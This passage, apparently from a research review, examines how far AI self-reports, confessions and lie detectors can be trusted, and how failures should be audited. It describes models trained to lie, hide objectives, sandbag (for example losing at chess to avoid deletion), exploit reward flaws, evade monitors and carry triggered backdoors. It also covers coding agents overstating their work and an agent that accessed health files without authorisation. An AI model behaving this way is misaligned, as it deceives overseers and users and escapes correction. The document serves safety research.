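Balanced accuracy fell partly because the researchers set the threshold so that each detector would flag about 1% of ordinary replies. The statement probe still ranked lies above honest replies fairly often, with an index of .75, but few lies scored high enough to pass the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more lies but also produce more false alarms, which is a serious drawback when lies are rare.

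The drop also has more than one cause. When Cooney and colleagues instructed an ordinary model to show the gender behaviour, the "did you lie?" probe scored .85, so fine-tuning probably explains its poor result on the trained gender organisms. The other two detectors were near chance even with instructions, which suggests they could not detect this kind of lie at all. A detector's success on models told to lie is therefore weak evidence that it will work on models that learned to lie in training.

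The fourth detector was another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the whole conversation, including the reasoning trace, and judged whether the reply was a lie. It scored .82 on the verified organisms. But Cooney and colleagues had already discarded replies whose traces did not reveal the hidden belief, which gave the judge an advantage. The score therefore does not measure how well the judge would do with a model whose trace left the belief out.

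This problem is hard to avoid because researchers can prove that a model is lying only if they can detect the lie. Lies that escape all their methods never enter the test. Verification makes the labels more trustworthy, but it leaves a sample of lies that are easier to detect.

### Confessions to faults that nobody planted

Many earlier model organisms started from Llama 3.3 70B, so Cooney and colleagues also questioned the original version of that model. They asked 40 questions about each of four faults, such as inventing citations or promoting itself. Nobody had trained the model to have these faults, but 17.5% to 20% of its answers about each one were false confessions. Over all 160 questions, it gave 31 false confessions, while the two original Qwen models gave one and four.

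Small changes in wording also changed the answers. The original Llama answered yes to "Do you have a hidden objective?" and no to "Do you have a secret objective?" Another team's model organism, built from Llama and given a hidden objective, gave the same two answers. A researcher who questioned only the organism might have taken its first answer as a confession. The organism also claimed to have a secret objective to take over the world, which was not the objective its creators had given it.

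When faults are rare, even a low rate of false confession can produce more false confessions than true ones. Suppose that one model in 100 invents citations and always admits it. If the other 99 falsely confess 20% of the time, only about 5% of confessions will be true. If they falsely confess 2.5% of the time, the highest rate among the Qwen models, about 29% will be true.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that sound methods based on self-reports may still fail on Llama, because a Llama-based organism may be unable to report its own objective. Earlier failures with such organisms are therefore weaker evidence against self-reports from newer models than they might seem.

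### Asking a model whether it has just lied

Researchers can avoid some of the doubts about planted faults by provoking lies in ordinary models. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) did this in 12 settings with eight model families and collected about 200,000 labelled examples. In one setting, a model solved a chess position when told to play well, but chose a losing move when told that too high a rating would lead to its deletion.

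Hopkins and colleagues first labelled lies by simple signs, such as a model changing its answer after a user gave an opinion. They then had GPT-5 review the cases with full information, and about 25% of the labels changed. Many apparent cases of sycophancy were probably random variation, since a model may answer differently when asked the same question twice. If the revised labels are right, a perfectly accurate self-report would have agreed with only about 75% of the original labels.

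The largest Qwen model tested reached an accuracy index of .98 to .99 at identifying lies with simple questions. Gemma 3 27B ranged from .46 to .80, depending on the type of lie and the wording, and smaller models were close to chance. Some of the prompts explicitly told the model to lie, so a high score may reflect the model's ability to read those instructions rather than any memory of intending to deceive.

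Models of every size did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" This fits the leniency that models showed towards code in their own earlier replies. However, the simplest self-report allowed only a one-letter answer, while the third-person version let the model explain its reasons first, which may account for some of the gap.

Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma to identify its own lies. Its accuracy index rose from .60 to .95 on the types of lie used in training, but reached only .70 to .75 on other types. They suggest the model learned features of each setting, such as the way models deny an ability, rather than anything general about lying.

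The model may also have no access to the cause of its answer. In one setting, a model learned from examples that the starred option was always correct. It then chose a wrong option because of the star and gave a plausible reason that didn't mention it. If the star did not influence how the model produced its explanation, the model was making up a reason rather than hiding the real one. Training cannot teach a model to report a cause it has no access to, although another reader could still notice the star.

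### Training a model to admit its mistakes

If a model does know what it did, training might make it more willing to say so. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2026) tried this with GPT-4.1 and a small set of factual questions. The assistant answers correctly in half of the 770 training examples and incorrectly in the other half. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. Training on both of the assistant's replies taught the model to make mistakes as well as to admit them.

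The researchers tested the model on four longer tasks in which its instructions contained a hidden objective and an order to keep it secret. In one, the model had to book visitors' flights only on American Airlines, even though this cost far more. In another, it organised a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside address. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model directly whether it had hidden goals.

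Before training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective. Afterwards it almost always admitted to having one, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of control cases. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real cases detected with the share of confessions that are true, rose from 0 to .98. Follow-up questions recovered 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task.

This is a large effect from very little training, but the task is easier than reporting a tendency. The objective was written in the model's instructions, which were still in the conversation when the questions began. The researchers counted a confession as true if the model had received a hidden objective, whether or not it had carried it out. The model could therefore succeed by disclosing an instruction, without knowing anything about its own habits. Li and colleagues acknowledge that results might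 differ for objectives acquired through training.

Some of the improvement may also come from disobedience, since the model had to defy an order to keep quiet in order to answer honestly. In a separate test of conflicts between the developer's instructions and the user's, the trained model followed the developer's in 61% of cases, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this reduced obedience probably contributed to the confessions but was not the main cause.

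The confessions did not make the model behave better. It completed the hidden objectives about as often as before and was just as good at evading a monitor.

### Which mistakes to train on

The method depended on training the model to give wrong answers. When Li and colleagues trained it only on the admissions, and supplied the wrong answers as text it had not learned to produce, the follow-up questions recovered no details on any task, and detection fell sharply on two of the four. Li and colleagues suggest that the full training first makes the model less truthful about its answers and then corrects this, which has a stronger effect than practising honesty it already has. When they trained it only to give wrong answers, the accuracy of its admissions fell from 99% to 72%.

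The admissions also had to match what the model believed. Li and colleagues selected very hard questions on which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training it to admit that those answers were false mostly removed the improvement on the hidden objectives, while training it to call them true restored much of that improvement. A factually correct admission can therefore be poor training in honesty if the model doesn't believe it.

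In a follow-up to the same work, Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that the method can seriously reduce a model's accuracy. They tested trained models on factual questions that the original GPT-4.1 could answer. A model trained with supplied wrong answers got 48% of them wrong, which makes it poorly suited to tasks such as answering a shop's letters.

Chaurasia and colleagues hoped to avoid this by training on mistakes that GPT-4.1 already makes. The error rate fell to 11%, close to the 9% they report for the original model in one place, though elsewhere they put the original's rate at essentially zero. But the honesty transferred much less well. In one test, they gave each model a right or wrong answer and told it to defend that answer and conceal any mistake. The model trained on supplied errors confessed 48 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. For the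 model trained on its own errors, the difference was five points, about the same as with no training.

The researchers could not explain the difference. One possibility was that a model believes its own mistakes, so learning to admit them does not teach it to be honest. But training on GPT-4.1's frequent mistakes worked no worse than training on its occasional ones. All the results come from one model, mostly with a single training run for each version.

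A developer could keep the original model for customers and use the trained version only for questioning. Li and colleagues tested this by showing the trained version conversations that the original GPT-4.1 had produced. It detected hidden objectives almost as well but recovered fewer details. Strictly speaking, this is one model's report on another's conduct. The trained version's success suggests that much of the information came from the conversation rather than from self-knowledge.

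### Five settings at Anthropic

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (2025), Wang, Treutlein and co-authors at Anthropic tested honesty training on a wider range of faults. They used an ordinary Claude model in two settings and, in three others, models that they or colleagues had trained to lie or hide something.

| Setting | What the model does | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
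| Harmful request | Gives a wrong answer when the user plans to cause harm | Answers correctly when the question is neutral |
| Role with a reason to lie | Makes false statements to suit the role | Gives a different answer when asked neutrally |
| Secret instruction | Obeys an instruction written in code but denies knowing about it | Obeys new instructions in the same code |
| Password | Does badly at maths unless the prompt contains a password | Solves the problems when the password is present |
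| Hidden goal | Exploits flaws in the program that scores its replies, but denies it | Also exploits flaws that its training did not cover |

The evidence is weakest for the password setting. Getting the maths wrong is that model's normal behaviour, so it may not recognise the answers as false. When the researchers had the model continue the conversation after a wrong answer, it admitted the mistake 77% of the time. But it also claimed to have made a mistake after 40% of correct answers.

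Wang and colleagues did not train on examples from the five settings, because developers who already know the right answer don't need a self-report. Their best method trained models to answer honestly when unrelated prompts encouraged deception. This raised the average share of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and to 65% when combined with prompts that encouraged honesty.

The improvement supports the claim that the models had been lying, since unrelated training could not have taught them the missing facts. But the harmful-request setting may exaggerate the improvement. The researchers had selected questions that Claude got wrong, so its honesty rate there started at 0%. Any change that reshuffled its answers would have raised that rate, and a rise to 50% in that setting alone would add 10 points to the five-setting average. Even with the best combination of methods, about a third of the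 answers were dishonest.

Wang and colleagues had less success in improving self-reports about past answers. Before any honesty training, the models could identify their own false statements with an average accuracy index of .82, and the best method raised this only to .88. The models' creators had trained them to lie but not to defend the lies when asked to act as a lie detector, so a more thoroughly deceptive model might identify its false statements less accurately.

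### Adapters that describe a hidden behaviour

Reliable self-reports are especially valuable for the rarest faults, which may appear only when a prompt contains a particular word or topic and which ordinary testing could miss for years. One way to get such reports is to train an adapter, a small add-on that changes a model's answers but leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In earlier work, researchers trained a single adapter on many model organisms, hoping it would make any new model describe its hidden behaviour.

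*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested that adapter on seven versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with different planted behaviours. One version switches to French when a rare marker appears, and another adds a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes. The share of accurate reports ranged from 100% for some behaviours to zero for others. Where the adapter failed, more than 95% of its reports described a behaviour that the model did not have.

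Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a separate adapter for each model. They run the model on prompts from its own fine-tuning data and on neutral prompts, and record its internal activity at the end of each prompt. They then calculate

behaviour direction = average activity on training prompts − average activity on neutral prompts

The adapter learns to answer general questions, such as whether anything is unusual about how the model responds, while keeping the model's internal activity close to this direction. On its own, this constraint can make the model act out the behaviour, for instance by answering in French instead of saying that it switches to French. An added penalty therefore keeps the answer in ordinary descriptive English.

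These adapters detected all seven behaviours and falsely reported others about half as often as the earlier adapter. Kutsyk and Zieliński also report that the adapters predicted broad misbehaviour that was not obvious from the training data. But the method requires the training data, which customers and outside auditors rarely have. An auditor who does have it could also search it for poisoned recipes.

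False confessions remain a concern because the practice answers begin with words like "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is that", which encourages every model to confess to something. The study included only one model without a hidden behaviour as a control, too few to show how often such models would confess falsely.

### OpenAI's confessions

OpenAI's confession method can be used after any kind of task and does not require a planted fault. The model writes a confession that lists the instructions and aims its answer should have satisfied, assesses whether the answer satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties. The method rewards the confession only for its honesty.

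In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a number after each sentence as though it had counted the words, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, the model reported that it had failed to meet the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. The most prominent result is a false-negative rate of 4.4%, averaged across the tests. This is the chance that the model both misbehaves and fails to confess:

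false-negative rate = m × (1 − s)

Here m is the share of replies in which the model misbehaves, and s is the share of those replies in which it confesses. The rate can be low because the model usually confesses or because it seldom misbehaves. A model that misbehaves in 1% of its replies and never confesses scores 1%, which looks better than 4.4%.

| Replies with misbehaviour | Share confessed if the false-negative rate is 4.4% |
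|---|---|
| 100% | 96% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 20% | 78% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 5% | 12% |

OpenAI's 4.4% is an average over tests with different rates of misbehaviour, so no single row describes the result. Someone deciding whether to rely on confessions would need to know s itself and the share of good replies for which the model falsely confesses.

OpenAI reports something close to s for one experiment. It trained a model with a weak grader that the model could fool, and used an equally weak grader for the confessions. As training went on, the model's answers fooled the grader more often but became less accurate. The model also became more likely to confess when it had broken the instructions, and by the end it almost always did. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a story that will satisfy a judge. This is encouraging because the dishonesty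 in the answers arose from training and wasn't planted.

### Whether the confessions became more honest

Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the study by Wang and colleagues, doubts that confession training made GPT-5 Thinking more honest. The tests gave the model reasons to misbehave but little reason to lie about it afterwards, and it already confessed fairly well before the training. Marks argues that honesty training works when it corrects lies the model would otherwise have told, and he sees little sign of such lies here.

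The failed confessions support Marks's view. OpenAI says almost all of them came from confusion, for example when instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed a mistake. After Marks raised the question, team members checked the model from before confession training and found no deliberate omissions there either. If neither version was hiding anything, confessions may have improved after training because the model became more thorough.

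Boaz Barak and Gabe Wu, who worked on the method at OpenAI, accept much of this. Barak agrees that the tests were not meant to provoke dishonest confessions and that the untrained model already confessed well. But he and Wu point out that the trained model improved and was not simply learning to please its grader. The training grader assessed whether a confession was accurate in general, while the tests used a different judge, which checked whether the confession mentioned the particular misbehaviour.

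That answers one objection but doesn't rule out Marks's explanation. Wu notes that the training grader tended to favour longer confessions, and a longer confession is more likely to mention any given fault. False confessions also rose slightly on some tests, as we would expect if the model had become more willing to list possible faults. Wu thinks that honesty may also have improved, and that trying harder to find the truth is close to honesty for most purposes.

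He considers the weak-grader experiment better evidence because the model learned to cheat and still confessed. The experiment had no comparison model that learned to cheat without confession training. Wu expected such a model to confess much less accurately, Barak expected its accuracy to stay flat, and Marks thought it might improve. Marks would also like to see the method tested on a model that gives dishonest confessions before training. Barak is more interested in training confessions on a much larger scale, across all of a model's tasks, to see whether they stay honest.

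## Checking self-reports against failures in ordinary use

If a developer collected confessions across all of a model's tasks, nearly all of them would come from ordinary use rather than staged tests. Reading every session would cost too much, so staff would probably read only the ones in which the model confessed. They would then not learn how many failures the model hadn't confessed.

### Auditing the sessions without a confession

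Suppose a model handles 100,000 sessions and reports a failure in 1,000 of them. Staff check all 1,000 and find 100 real failures. They also read a random 1,000 of the other 99,000 sessions and find two failures. Because they read only one in 99 of those sessions, the two failures imply about 198 across all 99,000. The model therefore reported roughly 100 of 298 failures, a sensitivity of about 34%. Dividing 100 by the 102 failures that staff found would overstate sensitivity at 98%, because it leaves out the failures in sessions that nobody read.

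Medical researchers call this error verification bias. It arises when patients who test positive are more likely to have the definitive examination, such as a biopsy, than patients who test negative. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a widely used correction in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a formula that amounts to

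sensitivity = (n₁ × f₁) / (n₁ × f₁ + n₂ × f₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of sessions with and without a confession, and f₁ and f₂ are the shares of checked sessions in each group that contain a failure. The mistake is easy to make. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 medical test studies, 26% of which had unrecognised verification bias.

The correction assumes that, within each group, whether a session is checked does not depend on whether it contains a failure. If staff mostly read sessions in which a customer complained, they would probably find more failures than in a random sample and underestimate the model's sensitivity.

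Even a random audit gives a very imprecise estimate when it finds only two failures. The 95% interval for the number of missed failures runs from about 24 to 714, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 12% to 81%. The correlation between confessions and failures is about .18 but could be anywhere from .10 to .28. If staff read 10,000 of the sessions without a confession and found 20 failures, the interval for sensitivity would narrow to 25–45%.

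Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in a simulated screening programme with 5,000 patients, 10% of whom had the definitive examination. The test's true accuracy index was .75, but 95% of the corrected estimates fell between .58 and .86. A study that gave the definitive examination to all of its 100 patients would have been about as precise. They also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that found no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, which one missed case would have lowered to 70%.

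Staff can find more failures for the same effort by auditing a larger share of suspicious sessions and weighting the results to correct for it. One possible signal is how users respond, and *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using AI models to find failures this way. Suppose that 5,000 of the 99,000 sessions contain a complaint. Staff read 500 of these and find 15 failures, which suggests about 150 in all 5,000. They also read 500 of the other 94,000 sessions and find none. This is good evidence of at least 80 or so missed failures, up from 24 before. But by the 3/n rule, the sessions without a complaint could still contain about 560 more, so the upper limit has hardly improved.

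The audit also has to be very accurate. If staff wrongly count one good session in 1,000 as a failure, they should expect one such mistake in the original audit, which found only two failures.

### Coding agents' reports on real work

No published study seems to compare a language model's trait ratings or forecasts with its failures in ordinary use. The closest research concerns coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands for programmers. An agent usually ends its work by reporting what it did, and researchers can compare this report with a log of its commands.

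In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from randomly chosen real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate collection of 339 disputed claims, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent reported "Done" after running 225 tests successfully but sending its changes to the wrong place.

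Yang and colleagues counted a claim as unfaithful if it went beyond what the records established, whether or not the agent knew better, so the 37% is not a rate of lying. It also does not measure the share of failures that the agents admitted, which someone relying on the reports would most want to know. The disputed claims cannot be used to estimate that share either, because Yang and colleagues included only claims that the agent conceded or corrected after a user challenged them.

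In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) found that agents' reports on 5,851 sessions mentioned about one action in eleven on average, whether or not the session later needed human correction. A report's level of detail was therefore not a useful warning in these sessions that the work had gone badly. This result concerns the reports' completeness rather than their truth, since leaving out routine actions is not dishonest.

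Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure false claims with an AI judge, but it accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a human coder rejected, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts. Yang and colleagues had more success with GPT-6 Astra. It caught 60% of the unfaithful claims that human annotators had marked when it was simply asked to find them, and 87% when it was given guidance based on common types of error. An AI auditor may therefore be good enough to extend a human audit, but researchers need to measure its errors first.

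Checking self-reports against users' objections takes less work than an audit. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a user corrected or objected to what an agent had done. Agents had misreported their own work in about 23% of these episodes. However, users can object only to failures they notice, and many rely on the agent's report to notice them, so a convincing false report can prevent an objection. Researchers who used objections as the criterion would then count some of the most misleading reports as accurate.

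These three studies overlap because they all used sessions from the same public collection, SWE-chat, and most of its sessions involve one product, Claude Code. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) used different data in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. They compared agents' descriptions of 23,247 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) with the changes themselves. An automatic score flagged only 1.7% of the descriptions as seriously inconsistent.

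Verification bias affects that figure too. Gong and colleagues checked 600 descriptions by hand and found that the score flagged 55% of the inconsistent ones and that 74% of its flags were correct. These percentages fit 31 flags, 23 of them correct, and 19 misses. Flagged descriptions would then make up about 5% of the sample, three times their share of the whole collection, so the 55% is probably too high. Begg and Greenes's correction lowers it to about 28% and raises the estimated share of inconsistent descriptions from 1.7% to 4.6%. Both corrected figures are rough because the unflagged descriptions were not a simple random sample either.

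The remaining gap between 4.6% and 37% is largely due to different definitions of failure. Gong and colleagues counted descriptions that were clearly wrong as a whole, while Yang and colleagues counted any report with even one unsupported claim. Anyone who scores self-reports against failures in use has to choose a definition first, and that choice can change the base rate by a factor of eight.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

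When failures are too rare for an audit of practical size to find, researchers can try to forecast them from smaller tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to that query shows the behaviour being studied. One customer's letter might elicit a lie once in a million replies and another's once in a hundred, though a single reply to either would probably be truthful.

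Researchers can estimate this probability by collecting many replies to the same query and counting the failures. If the behaviour is producing a particular text, they can instead calculate the model's probability of producing it, which takes much less compute and works even when the probability is tiny. But a model can word a lie in many ways, so studies of honesty would usually have to collect replies. With 100 replies per query, these studies would rarely detect failures that have a probability far below 1%.

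Jones and colleagues then convert each probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The method relates each of the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, predicts that in many cases these points lie close to a straight line. Extending the line estimates the elicitation probability of the worst query in a much larger set.

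Suppose that among 1,000 test letters, the top 1% each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of prompting a lie, and the worst letter has a one-in-10,000 chance. From the worst 1 in 100 to the worst 1 in 1,000, the exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third each time the number of letters grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 letters would then have about a 1 in 460 chance, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

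The chance of at least one lie in n replies to different letters also depends on all the less risky letters:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If a million letters each have a one-in-a-million chance of prompting a lie, the chance of at least one lie is 63%, even though no single letter looks risky.

Jones and colleagues tested the method by using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the elicitation probability of the worst query among up to 90,000, and the chance of at least one failure among up to 500,000. In tests of whether models would reveal how to make dangerous substances, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Some forecasts missed by far more, so the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The forecasts were closer for multiple-choice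 questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the average error was five percentage points.

None of these tests measured lying. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as those in real use, an assumption that fails if people change their behaviour in response to the model. The line depends on only ten queries, so one unusual query can shift it a lot. Jones and colleagues never checked a forecast for more than 500,000 queries, whereas a widely used model may answer billions.

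Later tests have not closed that gap. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied extreme value theory to 7,725 paraphrases of 309 harmful requests. They used 30% of the paraphrases to forecast risk in the other 70%, a set little more than twice as large. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applied the forecasting method outside language models and trained agents so that their worst failures were easier to forecast.

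A forecast that may be wrong by a factor of ten can still reveal an inaccurate self-report. If researchers forecast 50 lies per million letters, a model that predicts it will tell none is probably wrong, but they could not tell whether a prediction of 20 was more accurate than one of 100.

### Replaying real conversations before release

Developers already have realistic queries in their records of earlier models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used these records in a method called deployment simulation. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write another. An AI grader counted failures in the new replies to forecast the model's failures after release. After the release, the same grader counted failures in real conversations.

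The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies. Calculator hacking means that the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched the web.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Claiming to have finished work it had not | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
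| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method correctly forecast a threefold rise in lying about tools, but its forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and the real environment, which better engineering might remove. Across three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of .91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of failure are much more common than others, and individual forecasts can still be far off, as the one for calculator hacking was.

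Their main hypothesis was that the simulation's forecasts would be more accurate than a guess that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Over all 20 categories of failure, the forecasts were no more accurate than the guess, although they were more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half.

The simulation largely avoids the problem of models recognising a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify evaluations, it labelled at least 98.9% of the traditional ones in each group as evaluations, but only about 5% of the real conversations and about 5% of the simulated ones.

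However, the same grader supplied the forecasts and the outcomes, so any kind of lie it overlooks is missing from both counts. A simulation of a million conversations would also probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

Rates like these could be a criterion for a model's own forecasts. Williams and colleagues scored their forecasts with a measure that would work equally well for self-reports. If a model forecasts a failure rate p and fails in K of N replies, the penalty is

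−(K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)) / N

Suppose a model fails in 259 of 100,000 replies. Before dividing by N, the score is 0.9 worse than a perfect forecast's if the model forecasts 281 failures, 88 worse if it forecasts 100, and about 1,180 worse if it forecasts one. A forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty after a single failure, so researchers need to agree on a minimum forecast in advance. They should also compare the self-report with the previous model's failure rate, because a self-report that predicts no better than that rate adds nothing to what the developer already knew.

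### Incident reports

The most serious failures may appear only in incident reports. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI learned that one of its agents had gained access in June to files from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. That incident refutes any claim that the agent would never do such a thing. But a researcher who checked the agent's self-report in July against the incidents known at the time would have counted its record as clean.

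Incident reports have the same main weakness as company theft records, in that nobody knows how many cases are missing. There are also too few incidents to give a useful estimate of the rate. If a company knows of one serious incident in 10 million sessions, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about one in 400 million to one in 1.8 million, even if the company has missed no others. An incident involving hundreds of copies of a model still counts as one event in this calculation, because the copies did not fail independently.

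Several of the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened during training or security tests, where models may have had unusual tools, goals or freedom. Dividing the number of those incidents by the number of customer conversations would produce a meaningless rate.

An incident is better evidence of whether an agent describes its past acts accurately, because investigators can compare what the agent reported at the time with the logs. They also need to know how the incident was discovered. If companies learn of some incidents only because an agent reported them, honest reports will be overrepresented among the known cases, and agents will look more candid than they are.
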